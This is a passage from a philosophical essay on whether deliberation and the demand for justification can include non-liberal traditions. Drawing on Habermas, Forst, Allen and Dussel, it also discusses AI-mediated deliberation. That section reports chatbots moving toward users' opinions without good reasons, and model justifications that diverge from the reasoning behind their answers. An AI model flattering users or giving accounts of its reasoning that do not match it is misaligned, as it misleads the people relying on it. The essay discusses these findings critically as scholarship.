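Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticizes the system's design. Participants write twice and rank twice, always alone, and never have to answer each other. They also don't choose the questions, which a language model generated from the designers' examples. The designers then removed any questions they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. He also thinks the designers misread Habermas, who wanted people to be open to agreement but did not require every discussion to end in one. Bernard Reber similarly finds that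 tools of this kind resemble sophisticated surveys more than deliberation.

Some of this is easy to fix. Palomo Hernández grants that a group could choose its own questions for the machine. His complaint that the designers add up preferences like utilitarians fits a 2022 predecessor better than the later system, which combines rankings. A deeper fault is that participants never talk to each other. The woman can criticize the group's statement, but she cannot ask the jurist why he holds his view and get an answer. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that private mediation does little to build trust and empathy, though it also frees people from the wish to please the group. People could get some of both benefits by discussing the machine's draft among themselves.

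Forst would raise a different objection, that the machine gives each person's ranking equal weight, whatever the reason behind it. In the province where nine-tenths of the people want to close the minority's houses of worship, it might produce a compromise that lets the minority hold services only at home. Most people might like this compromise, but the minority can still validly reject it. Giving minority opinions extra weight does not solve this, because a qualified veto depends on the quality of an objection, not on how many people share it.

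AI could still write drafts, because (D) does not restrict who may suggest a norm. A machine might have found the third draft that the woman and the jurist lacked, but they would then have had to test it by asking whether anyone's objection to it was reciprocal and general.

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes an untested design that responds to several of the critics' objections. The system would trace each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, partly by removing a contribution and regenerating the clause to see what changes, so people could ask why a clause is there. Every draft would name the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, normally up to three per round, and the group could refuse to ratify the result.

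### Translating and summarizing what people say

The labourer's first difficulty is that nobody has told him about the norm. A telephone service could explain it in his dialect and record his spoken answer, so he would not need to read, write or join an association. This would do more than a better draft to meet Habermas's condition that nobody with a relevant contribution be left out.

He may also be the person the system misunderstands most. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who speak non-standard English or other languages. An assistant that explains the question might also influence his answer. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) report a small test in which two chatbots from 2024 and 2025 both tended to move towards the user's opinion on contested values,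 often without good reasons. If every participant prepares with such an assistant, the jurist and the woman may each arrive more certain but no better informed about the other.

To include more people, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the system would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each group of ten tables, and finally for all ten groups together. People could inspect the statements at every stage. This remains a proposal, because the 2024 experiments tested groups of no more than five. Tessler and colleagues worry that statements for large groups could become bland, and they note that people already find it hard to check whether a statement based on a thousand opinions includes opinions that nobody expressed.

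Including all of humanity would take ten such stages. If a point that one person raised had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of reaching the final statement. A common opinion would do much better, because people would raise it at millions of tables. The process would therefore lose mainly rare objections, and on Forst's view a rare objection can be decisive. Organisers could reduce this risk by keeping a separate list of objections that no stage may delete, but somebody would still have to read the list.

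A summary also removes much of what Benhabib wants people to hear. "Some participants mentioned risks in childbirth" does not convey what the woman saw when her sister gave birth, or why she still wants to live under religious law. The organisers could attach her recording to the summary, but few delegates could listen to many of these. *Habermolt* (2026) makes a similar point about participants, who must still read, write and return as a discussion develops, however fast the AI mediator works.

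### Simulating people who are absent

As a remedy, *Habermolt* proposes giving participants AI representatives that deliberate for them. If the woman instructs her representative and can overrule it, this is much like sending a human advocate, and it respects her right to justification. But she might have changed her mind if she had heard the arguments herself, and a representative that learned only her present opinions may not discover that.

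In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine, Franklin and colleagues address alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on suitable goals and values. They argue that AI systems should act on agreements that the affected people would reach, and approximate these when real negotiation would take too many resources. A system could follow a rule, work out what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way, or simulate the bargaining. The simulation could include people who have sent no representative.

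They measure the benefit of an arrangement x by multiplying each person's gain from it, compared with having no agreement:

∏ Δuᵢ(x)

If two people gain 4 each, the product of their gains is 16, but if one gains 7 and the other gains 1, it is only 7, so the measure favours even gains. The system should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using it.

This differs from Forst's view in two ways. First, if the starting point is serfdom, a landowner loses by its abolition, so abolition scores badly unless someone compensates him. Under Forst's qualified veto, the landowner's objection would not count. Second, under the formula, it makes sense to ask people only when the information is worth the effort. Forst thinks we owe people a chance to answer even if a computer could predict what they would say. Levine and colleagues allow for other standards,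 including what nobody could reasonably reject, and they consider actual bargaining especially important in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement. Setting a worldwide norm on human nature would be such a situation.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, distinguish a "soft" version of Habermas's programme, which simulates people's objections, from a "hard" version, which uses actual discourse. They cite Flechtner's finding that simulations by language models still fall short in deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. In their own study, they gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas and questioned their answers. The models defended their answers fairly well, but on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, a model's justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning that preceded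 its answer. A simulated labourer might therefore argue fluently for a conclusion that the system had reached on other grounds, and this fluency would not be evidence that the real labourer agreed.

W. Russell Neuman's *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that a language model might not need to simulate particular people. Rawls's parties become impartial by forgetting who they are, whereas a model trained on the writings of many kinds of people might combine their perspectives into a "view from everywhere". Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and warns that the model may only average its training texts, or repeat the liberal vocabulary its developers rewarded. Benhabib would call it substitutionalism on a larger scale, since no actual person would be there to say something unexpected or correct the model. The average would also barely reflect people who have written little, like the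 labourer.

Simulation is most useful before a real conversation. Organisers could ask a model what a labourer in a remote district might object to, revise the draft, and then ask the labourer himself. They could not ask future people, so a simulation could suggest objections that the living had overlooked but could not give anyone's consent.

### Who decides what the AI should value

The results of these uses depend partly on what developers train the systems to do. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why the people an AI system affects should choose its norms, rather than experts in ethics. Reasonable people disagree about morality, so nobody can be sure which norms are correct, and nobody can justify imposing norms by claiming that they are. A democratic decision might provide a political justification instead.

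They think this argument works best as a protection against illegitimate coercion, but only if its supporters can show that an AI system's norms can coerce its users, that this coercion is illegitimate without a democratic decision, and that such a decision can justify it when a decision by experts could not. They conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and suggest combining the two with safeguards against a monopoly over AI.

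Forst would give the public a role however certain the experts were, because he would not let even a perfect guardian decide alone. He could still let experts advise the public, as a doctor advises a patient who makes the final choice.

Steingrüber and Baum also distinguish deciding what an AI system should value from the techniques developers use to train it. A company might train a model on moral judgements from millions of people, while its managers alone decided what the model was for. The labourer could then answer every question he received through the telephone service and still have no say in how the company used his answers.

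## What taking part would ask of non-liberal traditions

Even if the telephone service reaches the labourer, and he and the woman both join the discussion, the jurist might want to stay away. He would have to answer people whom his tradition ranks below him and put his case in terms that unbelievers can use. He could not make others obey everything he believes God commands. Outsiders would also listen to his society's members as well as to its council. These are all burdens for a non-liberal tradition, meaning one that does not treat equal individual liberty as its highest public value. Some follow from Habermas's and Forst's theories, while others depend on how the discussion is organised.

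### Answering people of lower rank

In many traditions, people learn to judge by first obeying someone who judges better. A novice sweeps a monastery yard for a year and understands only afterwards why the abbot told him to. If the abbot had to convince him first, the novice would judge the training by the standards it is meant to change. A jurist who has studied for twenty years can similarly argue that a labourer who wants him to defend a ruling would judge it by untrained standards.

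Forst can accept most of this. He thinks people can make many ethical decisions without justifying them to everyone, and a monastery's training is a good example as long as the novice can leave. The jurist could likewise keep his title and his authority as an interpreter of religious texts. But his council makes law for people who never entered a monastery. They may ask why they must obey it, and he can no longer reply that they are unqualified to ask. If his tradition regards rank as part of the truth, this is a real loss that no change of procedure would remove.

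It is less clear how much else a tradition must change. In *Deliberative Democracy and Multiculturalism*, the political philosopher Monique Deveaux (2017) describes a case from South Africa, whose 1996 constitution protected both women's equality and African customary law. The two conflicted over marriage. In 1998 the South African Law Commission consulted people from different communities, who bargained and compromised until they widely agreed on a reform that improved customary marriage without abolishing it.

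Another political theorist, Sarah Song, wants governments to secure political equality and individual freedom in all such deliberations. Deveaux replies that people dispute what gender equality means, so a government is unlikely to achieve much by defining it before consulting the community. She would require only that nobody dominates the others, that everyone is included, and that people can reopen the agreement later. A tradition would have to change less to meet these conditions than to meet Song's, but chiefs who negotiate with wives on such terms have already conceded a lot.

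Letting wives take part in the discussion may not be enough to include them effectively. In *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women*, Deveaux warns that subordination in private relationships easily carries over into political discussion. A woman might not contradict her husband in front of a commission if she will go home with him afterwards.

### Translating religious reasons

Rawls allowed citizens to argue from religious doctrine if they later added political reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion. The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objected that many believers think they *ought* to base their decisions about justice on their faith. They cannot treat it as one consideration among others without ceasing to live as it requires. In *Religion in the Public Sphere*, Habermas finds this objection compelling and says that a state which protects religious ways of life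 cannot also demand that believers separate their political reasoning from their faith.

Habermas applies the requirement to give secular reasons to institutions rather than to individual believers. In newspapers, churches and public meetings, a believer may use purely religious language even if she knows no secular equivalent. But only secular reasons count in parliaments, courts and ministries. He would let the presiding officer of a parliament strike religious justifications from the record. Before a religious argument can influence a law, somebody has to translate it into terms everyone can assess.

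Believers and secular citizens share the work of translating religious statements. Secular citizens must allow that a religious statement may contain some truth, and help to restate it. Habermas contrasts this with Forst's view, which, like Rawls's, makes translation the believer's own duty.

A secular delegate could help the jurist restate his belief about the human form as the objection that children could not undo changes they never chose. But the jurist also believes that nobody may remake the human form even if every descendant would be grateful, and this belief cannot be restated in secular terms. He may keep saying it, but nobody could use it to justify a worldwide law.

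Wolterstorff would drop the filter and let legislators rely on religious reasons too. Habermas answers that a religious majority could then impose laws on a minority that has no shared standard by which to judge them. He doubts that bargaining would solve the problem, because people can't divide salvation the way they divide money.

According to Habermas, believers must also take a considered view of rival religions, though they need not give up their own claim to truth. They must leave scientific questions to scientists, and find grounds within their own doctrine for equal rights and for the priority of secular reasons in politics. Secular citizens must stop seeing religion as a relic that will eventually die out. Habermas thinks this is just as hard, and concludes that the burdens are "not at all asymmetrical".

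Holst and Molander, in *Jürgen Habermas on Public Reason and Religion*, question Habermas's assumption that religious citizens carry an extra burden for which others should compensate them. *No proviso* goes further and calls his demand on secular citizens indefensible. It argues that the underlying problem is exclusion rather than unfairness, because Habermas understands both religious arguments and scientism, the belief that only science gives knowledge, in a way that keeps people who rely on them out of discourse.

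The burdens still seem unequal. Nobody can make a secular delegate open her mind, and her arguments count even if she refuses, but a believer's argument is lost unless someone translates it into secular language. In principle, Habermas's filter also excludes secular worldviews, such as the belief that evolution has destined human beings to redesign themselves. Wolterstorff points out that these are harder to notice than religious ones. Organisers who filter out only religious worldviews place a burden on believers that Habermas's theory does not require.

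Habermas also assumes that the believer lives in a secular state and has accepted its constitution for good reasons, but the jurist does not live in a secular state. Habermas concedes that only believers can decide whether a modernised faith is still the true faith, and that citizens will go on disputing his standard. In a long reflection, people could discuss the good life for centuries in whatever language they liked, and it would make sense to require translation only when they came to draft a norm that will bind everyone.

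### Whether the good comes first

Habermas and Forst rank moral norms above ethical values, so a council may not enforce its idea of a good life against a member's valid objection. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor denied that justice can come first in this way. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he argued that people orient their lives by goods they consider incomparably higher than others, such as holiness, honour or freedom. He thought such goods also motivate the philosophers who rank justice first, though their theories prevent them from saying so. If he is right, these philosophers are asking the jurist to put their highest good before his own.

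Habermas replies that philosophers can no longer show everyone which good is highest. They can explain what it means to judge impartially, but people's motives for doing so must come from elsewhere, such as their upbringing. This does not fully answer Taylor, and Habermas conceded something to him when he traced the commitment to morality to the self-understanding of the human species.

Forst argues that nobody may make holiness binding on everyone without reciprocal and general reasons, but he does not say that justice is worth more than holiness. In *The Right to Justification*, he allows that even a very traditional value may pass this test, and he fears that moral norms would lose their unconditional force without the test. He adds that both sides in the abortion dispute present their reasons as moral, which suggests they agree that moral reasons outweigh ethical ones.

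The jurist would also call his reasons moral, since he thinks God's law binds everyone. He objects that Forst's criteria turn it into an ethical conviction. Habermas has some sympathy with this objection and criticised Forst for treating religious convictions like ethical ones, because believers trace their religious convictions to a revelation and do not open its core to unlimited discussion.

Taylor seems right that equal standing is not a neutral starting point, but the jurist would gain little by starting from the highest good instead. Suppose a more powerful country believed that the highest good was self-improvement and decided to alter its neighbours' children as well as its own. If every country may act on its own highest good, the jurist can tell this one that it is mistaken about God, but he needs something like Forst's principle to explain why it wrongs people who disagree with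 it.

### What toleration protects

On Forst's account of toleration, believers whose tradition accepts this ranking can still think that their neighbours live badly. To tolerate a practice, people must object to it but also have reasons to accept it, and there must be a limit beyond which they would reject it. Someone with no objection to a practice is indifferent to it or approves of it, and so isn't tolerating it.

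Forst distinguishes two conceptions of toleration. On the *permission conception*, an authority lets a minority live by its beliefs if the minority accepts a lower status. The Edict of Nantes gave French Protestants this kind of toleration in 1598, and a later king revoked it. Kazanistan treats its non-Muslims similarly. On the *respect conception*, people who disagree deeply treat each other as equals and settle their common rules by reasons that are reciprocal and general.

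Forst finds an early version of the respect conception in the French Protestant philosopher Pierre Bayle. In 1686, Bayle answered Augustine's argument that terror can free people from religious error by saying that faith is not knowledge. When each side claims the truth and neither can prove it, they may not use force, but they need not doubt their own beliefs.

Forst asks a tradition only to respect each member's right to reasons. It need not teach its members to value choice, because he thinks people can reasonably deny that a chosen life is better than one spent in obedience to an inherited duty. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka wants to protect cultures because they give people options, and he wants members to be able to question and revise their convictions. He doubts that groups which reject personal choice will accept the right to reasons either. Forst replies that these groups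 rely on that right themselves when they protest against liberals who try to impose a way of life on them. This reply works well against a minority that protests, but less well against rulers who demand reasons from nobody.

A tradition that takes part loses the power to make others conform. In 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Bavarian law that required crosses in public school classrooms. Catholics could still hang crosses at home and in church, and still think unbelievers mistaken. Many people said the parents who had complained were intolerant. Forst answers that the parents were asking for equal status, while the majority was defending a privilege. That seems right, although people who have always had a privilege may not see losing it as equal treatment.

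### Peoples that decide as bodies

If a culture's claim to respect depends on its members, no council can state the culture's position once and for all. Peoples who make decisions together may see this as an old tactic, since governments that wanted their land preferred to deal with members individually.

Deveaux reports that Glen Coulthard, a political theorist from the Yellowknives Dene in northern Canada, has raised a related objection to Benhabib. Benhabib wants participants to treat their cultural identity as open to dispute. Indigenous peoples often base their claims to land and self-government on that identity, so they risk more than other participants do. A government could cite any disagreement among them as evidence that no people exists to make the claim.

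Neither Habermas nor Forst has to accept that conclusion. Canadians also disagree about what Canada is, and nobody infers that it has no right to its territory. Both theories require that members can object and that others take their objections seriously before relying on the people's answer. They do not require each member to send a separate delegate or cast a ballot. A people could deliberate in its own way, choose one speaker, and let members object if they think the speaker has misrepresented them.

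### Greeting, rhetoric and narrative

Iris Marion Young argued that someone can attend a discussion and have hardly any influence on it, which she called internal exclusion. For example, others may dismiss what a person says because of her status or the way she talks. Young thought that theorists who equate discussion with critical argument make this more likely, because they favour formal, orderly speech. Deveaux quotes David Kahane's complaint that one party must then give up its own ways, while the other believes its style is "culturally unmarked and universally applicable".

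Young wanted to add three other forms of communication. *Greeting* acknowledges people as participants before anyone argues with them. *Rhetoric* includes emotional and figurative language, fitted to a particular audience. *Narrative* lets people explain experiences and values that their listeners do not share. *Elements of Communicative Democracy* (Internet: Knowledge and Community) quotes a passage in which she says these forms supplement argument when people have little shared understanding. An elder who tells the delegates how each bend of a river got its name may show them why his people would not sell it, even if he never states a premise or a conclusion.

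A moving story can mislead, as can an argument, and one story does not show how common an experience is. Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式*, an article on forms of communication in deliberation, would admit rhetoric and narrative that meet minimum standards, and use them in different places and at different stages. This is compatible with Habermas's filter. The elder's story could show the delegates what is at stake, and they could then look for reasons that people without his history can assess.

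Most of Young's criticism applies to procedures. The rules Habermas borrowed from Alexy already let participants express attitudes, desires and needs, so an organiser who accepts only formal argument is stricter than Habermas. Deveaux thinks part of the problem lies in how Habermas divides what people say into claims about facts, claims about norms and sincere expressions of themselves. Some Indigenous speakers combine myth, history and law in ways that do not fit any of these categories. Institutions can sometimes adapt, as the Supreme Court of Canada did when it recognised Indigenous oral history as evidence in *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*. Coulthard is less hopeful about the case than Deveaux.

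Ordinary rules of procedure also affect who is heard. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* (2014) reports a large randomized experiment in which women's authority depended on the decision rule in combination with the number of women in the group. Under majority rule, women in groups with few women faced an unfavourable balance of interruptions when they spoke. Organisers can also exclude people through the agenda. A Quebec commission chaired by Taylor and the sociologist Gérard Bouchard studied how to accommodate religious and cultural differences but left out claims about Aboriginal identity and status. Organisers could change any of these arrangements without giving up the right to justification.

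### Answers from within three traditions

The legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Muslim born in Sudan, argues in *Islam and the Secular State* (2008) that Muslims need a secular state in order to live as Muslims. Fasting, for example, has religious value only if a person fasts from conviction, and the police cannot make anyone believe. Jurists have always disagreed about sharia, or Islamic law, so An-Na'im thinks a legislature that enacts one interpretation is enforcing the opinion of the people in power. He wants Muslims to bring their values into politics, but to support laws with reasons that other citizens can accept or reject without being accused of apostasy.

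On this view, Muslims could keep their worship, their schools of law and the jurists they choose to consult. They would have to stop using the state to enforce religious duties as such, and answer women and non-Muslims as equals when they make common laws. In return, they would be safer from rulers who favour a rival school. Many jurists would object that sharia also covers crime and inheritance, and that God did not make these parts optional. For them, taking part would mean giving up much more than An-Na'im suggests. Habermas himself holds that only Muslims can decide whose version of the faith is true.

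Confucian role ethics raises a different difficulty, about who holds the right to justification. The American philosophers Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames interpret Confucius as saying that a person consists of her roles, such as daughter, teacher and neighbour, with no separate individual underneath. Forst holds that a person has this right as a human being, whatever her roles.

People in lower roles can still object. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks Confucius whether a son is filial just by obeying his father, and Confucius answers that he must protest when his father is about to do wrong. But in the *Analects*, Confucius tells a son whose parents ignore him to remain respectful, and he does not say in either passage that parents owe their son a reason. A Confucian could reply that these roles are fair over a lifetime, since a son may later become a father. A daughter cannot,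 so this reply does not justify decisions that only fathers may make.

Confucians could keep their rituals, their deference to elders and their special duties to parents, but they would have to answer a daughter's objections as well as let her raise them. *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), by the Hong Kong political philosopher Joseph Chan, describes what they might gain. It treats rights as a fallback that people should not need while they care for each other, but that protects them when a relationship fails. A wife whose husband beats her needs something to appeal to besides his duty to be a good husband. Forst would want her to have that protection before he hits her, but he and Chan could agree on many laws.

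The Haudenosaunee, or Six Nations, who live on both sides of the Canada–United States border, are traditionally governed by a council of chiefs that talks until it agrees. Clan mothers choose the chiefs and can remove them. Taiaiake Alfred, a Mohawk political theorist, writes in *Peace, Power, Righteousness* (1999) that Indigenous leaders traditionally had no power to coerce and had to persuade individuals to pool their own power. Such a council is closer to Habermas's idea of discourse than most parliaments are, because a majority cannot outvote everyone else. The Haudenosaunee could keep this way of deciding and present a single position abroad, provided that members who disagreed could say so and get an answer.

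Deciding who belongs may be harder. In 1981 the elected Mohawk council at Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, ruled that members who married non-Indigenous people could no longer live there. The council feared that a small people would lose its land and identity if outsiders moved in. Other small peoples could share that concern, but a woman who has to move away from her parents can ask why the burden should fall on her. The council would have to answer her, and perhaps find another way to protect the community.

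The Haudenosaunee might gain a hearing as a people, which they have long sought. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief, travelled to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to consider their dispute with Canada, but the League never heard him. The next year the Canadian government replaced the traditional council on the Grand River in Ontario with an elected one. Some members had asked for elections, so the government could say that it was giving individuals a voice. But until 1951 Canadian law let only men vote for the new council, so the women who had chosen the chiefs had less say than before. Nothing in the theories of Habermas or Forst called for that procedure.

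## Whether the demand for justification belongs to one culture

The Canadian officials who replaced the Haudenosaunee council in 1924 could believe they were bringing a backward people a better form of government. Many colonial rulers saw their work that way. Amy Allen, one of Forst's critics, argues that Habermas still relies on a similar story, in which European societies have learned something others have yet to learn. If she is right, the jurist could fairly complain that the people inviting him to a discussion had ranked his society below theirs before he arrived.

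### Allen's argument against Habermas

Allen sets out her criticism of Habermas and the younger Frankfurt philosopher Axel Honneth in *The End of Progress* (2016). Applied to (D) and (U), it runs roughly as follows:

1. Habermas wants to defend his principles without appealing to God or timeless truths, and without reducing them to the customs of one society.
2. His derivation of (U) from the rules of argument fails, so he also needs his theory of modernization, on which people learned over centuries to settle disputes by reasons instead of inherited authority.
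3. He regards this learning as cumulative and as moving in one direction, so those who have been through more of it are better placed to judge norms.
4. European modernity then ranks above ways of life in which people treat a sacred law as beyond question.
5. If someone from such a society disputes (D), Habermas can explain the objection as belonging to a stage that others have outgrown.
6. He therefore cannot offer (D) as a neutral test between the two ways of life, because his defence of it already assumes that one of them is more advanced.

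Habermas's theory of stages dates from the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a society's norms develop through increasingly complex and comprehensive stages, parallel to those that Kohlberg had described in individuals. Gilligan's complaint about Kohlberg applies here on a larger scale, since people who rank ways of reasoning tend to find their own at the top.

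According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Allen thinks Habermas ended up in this position while trying to avoid both relativism and foundationalism. In foundationalism, a philosopher first establishes moral principles by reason alone and then applies them to society.

Habermas could reply that a theory of learning is not false just because it flatters the people who hold it. Modern chemists also think they know more than those who explained fire by a substance called phlogiston. But a chemist can weigh a metal before and after burning it, and a believer in phlogiston has to accept that it got heavier. Habermas likewise needs a reason that the jurist would have to accept by the jurist's own standards, and the theory of stages does not provide one. Allen's argument therefore undermines this defence of (D), though not (D) itself.

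In a passage that Martin Saar quotes in Azmanova, Saar and colleagues (2018), *Emancipation, Progress, Critique*, Allen separates progress as a fact, the development that supposedly led up to "us", from progress as an imperative, the aim of a more just society. She does not ask people to give up that aim. Saar doubts that she can keep the two apart, because calling a future change progress still places it in a story with a direction. But a government can resolve to end child labour without thinking that its country is ahead of its neighbours. It needs to know that children are better off in school, which does not require a theory of where history is going.

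### Habermas's later position

In *Also a History of Philosophy*, published in German in 2019, Habermas keeps the idea of learning but makes it less exclusively European. He begins with the Axial Age, the centuries around 500 BC when thinkers in Israel, Greece, India and China began to judge the existing world by a higher standard. He then follows only the Western line, in which philosophers argued with Christianity for centuries and took over some of its ideas in secular form. Habermas believes the results hold for everyone, but he says Western thinkers must defend this claim in discussion with people from other traditions, where they are one party among others and may have something to learn.

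This is a real concession, because Habermas now has to answer the jurist's objection as an argument. But the discussion would still follow Habermas's rules. The jurist might accept those rules among delegates, since he wants foreigners to listen to him, and still deny that the labourer may use them against the council at home. So agreement on how to talk across cultures does not by itself entitle every member of a culture to take part.

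### Allen's charge against Forst

In *The Right to Justification*, Forst calls the right "a historically operative idea" because people have relied on it in actual struggles, but he derives it from practical reason, the capacity to justify what one does. He therefore does not need a theory of stages. Allen separately objected, in her debate with him, that his conception of practical reason also comes from a particular culture and history.

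Forst says that giving reciprocal and general reasons is simply part of moral reasoning. Allen asks how he can tell whether he has described reason itself or only the way some people have learned to reason. Charles Taylor traced the belief in an autonomous, reasoning subject to modern Europe, and Allen adds that the concept of justification is central to the Christian theology of Paul, Augustine and Luther. She writes that if Forst answers that morality must rest on practical reason, this "sounds a bit like emphatically stamping one's foot" to a non-Kantian.

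Allen also points to how children learn morality. A toddler whose father tells her to share her toys cannot yet assess his reasons, and she obeys partly because he can scold her or withhold his affection. Later she can ask whether his authority was legitimate, but only by standards she learned from him. Allen concludes that people should be less confident that they can distinguish legitimate power from domination. Forst mostly accepts the description, though he thinks a child must learn to act for other people's sake and not merely to avoid punishment. He sees the difficulty as a reason to keep examining one's judgements. This seems partly right, since a daughter can use her father's lessons about sharing to criticise him when he favours her brother. But she may never notice a bias that runs through everything he taught her, and she is more likely to find it if she talks to people who grew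 up differently.

Forst mainly replies that Allen confuses the origin of a norm with its validity. He points out that early defenders of equal respect had no established European way of life to rely on. The Levellers, radicals in seventeenth-century England, argued that the king was his subjects' employee, and Pierre Bayle argued that atheists could be moral. Most of their contemporaries thought such ideas unreasonable, so it is misleading to say these critics were expressing the values of their culture.

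Forst also finds it contradictory to call the demand for justification a weapon of the weak, as Allen does, and then to treat it as valid only within European modernity. On that view, a woman elsewhere who protested against her subordination would hold what he calls "the wrong, non-European passport". The Haitian Revolution supports his argument. In 1789 the National Assembly in Paris declared that men are born free and equal in rights, but left slavery in place in the colonies. Two years later, enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose against their owners. It would be odd to call freedom a European value that they borrowed, since they applied it more consistently than the Assembly did.

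The reply has two limits. If the origin of a norm does not refute it, it does not support it either, so Forst still has to show that equal standing is valid. Also, people who protest against domination do not always ask for equality. A Russian peasant who petitioned the tsar against a cruel landlord was demanding a justification, but he might have been content with a kinder landlord, and might have thought that his wife had no right to petition anyone. Forst describes the demand for justification as a "deep grammar" of struggles for emancipation, which suggests that all such protesters accept reciprocity and generality. Their protests show only that people in many cultures object to arbitrary power.

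### Universal norms without a universal foundation

Allen's answer separates the moral norms people hold from the way they justify them. People may hold norms such as freedom, inclusion and respect for others, and may apply them to everyone. On justification, she defends *metanormative contextualism*. According to a review of her book in Critical Inquiry, this means that people always justify norms from within some way of life, and that nobody has access to what she calls an "über-context" from which to rank all ways of life.

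For example, a doctor may condemn forced marriage in every country while admitting that she learned to value consent from her family, her training and her country's laws. She need not claim that she would have reached the same view whatever her background. This answers Forst's objection about passports, because a woman who protests in another country has the same claim to respect as the doctor. Allen can also agree that a norm's origin does not make it invalid. Its history can still give people who hold it a reason for humility, especially if their predecessors used it to justify ruling others.

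Suppose, though, that the jurist justifies men-only councils from within his own way of life. Allen can tell him that he is wrong and that her norm applies to him, but she has no standard outside both their contexts to show him that he has made a mistake. Forst can say that he violates a duty that binds everyone who reasons morally. This may help Forst less in practice than it seems to, since the jurist rejects Forst's account of moral reasoning. Both philosophers would have to persuade him with reasons he can recognise, and Allen admits from the outset that they may run out of such reasons.

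Other critics question whether Allen's position is stable. Vogelmann, in *One step forward, two steps back*, argues that her proposal fails the criteria she sets for others, and finds a tension in her distinction between normative and metanormative commitments. *Progress, Normativity, and the “Decolonization” of Critical Theory* (Allen 2019), a reply to several critics, takes up George Steinmetz's complaint that she reached contextualism by eliminating alternatives without showing that she had considered them all. The reviewer in *Critical Inquiry* also finds it curious that she draws so little on voices from outside Europe and relies instead on Theodor Adorno and Michel Foucault.

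### Dussel and those outside the conversation

Enrique Dussel (1934–2023), an Argentine philosopher who worked in Mexico, challenged discourse ethics in a different way long before Allen's book. He debated this challenge with Apel from 1989 onward. Apel held that anyone who argues already assumes an ideal community of communication, in which everyone counts equally. Dussel asked about people the real community leaves out, such as the poor of Latin America.

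*La razon del otro* (Dussel, 1992) describes what excluded people do when they first speak up, which Dussel calls *interpellation*. They demand a part in the real community on the ground that they are persons. Suppose a sharecropper asks for some of the land that her family has worked for three generations. The landowner's title is valid under existing law, so he hears her request as begging or as a threat of theft. She cannot justify her request by the accepted norms because she is challenging them. He has to take her seriously as a person before he can see that she has given him a reason.

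This exposes a weakness in (D). Somebody has to identify "all possibly affected persons", and those already in the discussion may not notice whom they have missed. Dussel also thought that a community of communication depends on a community of life, because starving people cannot take part in a discussion. According to De Oliveira and Romero (2026), he bases ethics on the suffering of the oppressed and objects that Apel's universalism is abstract.

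The two also disagreed about whom a philosopher most needs to answer. Apel wanted to refute the moral sceptic. In *La ética de la liberacion ante la etica del discurso* (1994), Dussel argued that a philosophy of liberation could begin without doing so. He was more worried about the cynic, who holds power and sees no need to argue. A landowner, for example, may accept every step of Apel's argument and still send the police to evict a sharecropper.

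Apel did not think this was a reason to abandon discourse ethics. He concluded in *La ética del discurso ante el desafío de la filosofía latinoamericana* that the two theories could complement each other. *Latin American Political Thought as a Response to Discourse Ethics* goes further toward Dussel's position, arguing that discourse ethics can remain consistent only as part of a philosophy of liberation.

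Apel's conclusion is more persuasive. An excluded person's demand shows that the existing discussion was incomplete, but people still have to examine what she demands. If the sharecropper wanted the whole estate and the eviction of the landless family next door, that family could object, and her poverty would not settle the matter. Dussel is right, however, that an open invitation is not enough. The labourer in the test case may be working fourteen hours a day, so the organisers would have to pay him for his time as well as tell him about the norm. Dussel also makes it harder to see the demand for inclusion as a European export, because it often came from people Europeans had conquered.

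### Agreeing on norms for different reasons

People might agree on norms even if no one can find a foundation for them that everybody accepts. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, a paper for a workshop in Bangkok, Taylor (1996) proposed that groups with incompatible views of God and human nature could accept the same rules of conduct, each for its own reasons. He adapted the idea from Rawls's "overlapping consensus" among citizens of one country.

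One of Taylor's examples is a reform movement in Thai Buddhism. Its members could support human rights because Buddhism teaches non-violence and holds each person responsible for seeking enlightenment. A Western liberal who supports the same rights may instead appeal to human dignity and autonomy. Taylor hoped that such people would understand each other's reasons better after they had agreed, so they would not need to share a philosophy first.

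Taylor's proposal has advantages over asking everybody to accept Habermas's or Forst's theory. A Buddhist who refrains from torture because of his own deepest beliefs has a stronger motive than one who has merely signed a foreign document, and nobody has to concede that another civilisation was further ahead. The proposal also fits well with Allen's, since each group would justify a common norm from within its own way of life.

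Whether a consensus among the groups would secure equal standing for each person depends on what they agree to. All of them might forbid torture and slavery while several gave women no part in public decisions, and the consensus would then not change the position of the woman in the test case. People who agree for different reasons may also disagree when a new question comes up, much as the jurist and the woman could endorse the same words about human dignity and mean different things.

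The word "unforced" is also ambiguous. If a consensus is unforced whenever no group coerces another, the council can accept it for everyone it governs. If it must also be unforced for the members of each group, the council's acceptance is not enough, for the reason Forst gave in discussing a culture's claim to respect. Taylor's approach is therefore most promising if equal standing is itself one of the norms that people accept for different reasons. An-Na'im and Chan have offered Islamic and Confucian arguments that go some way towards equal standing, but many members of their traditions reject those arguments. A consensus that required everyone's agreement could not include equal standing until those members changed their minds.

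### The statement on Israel and Gaza

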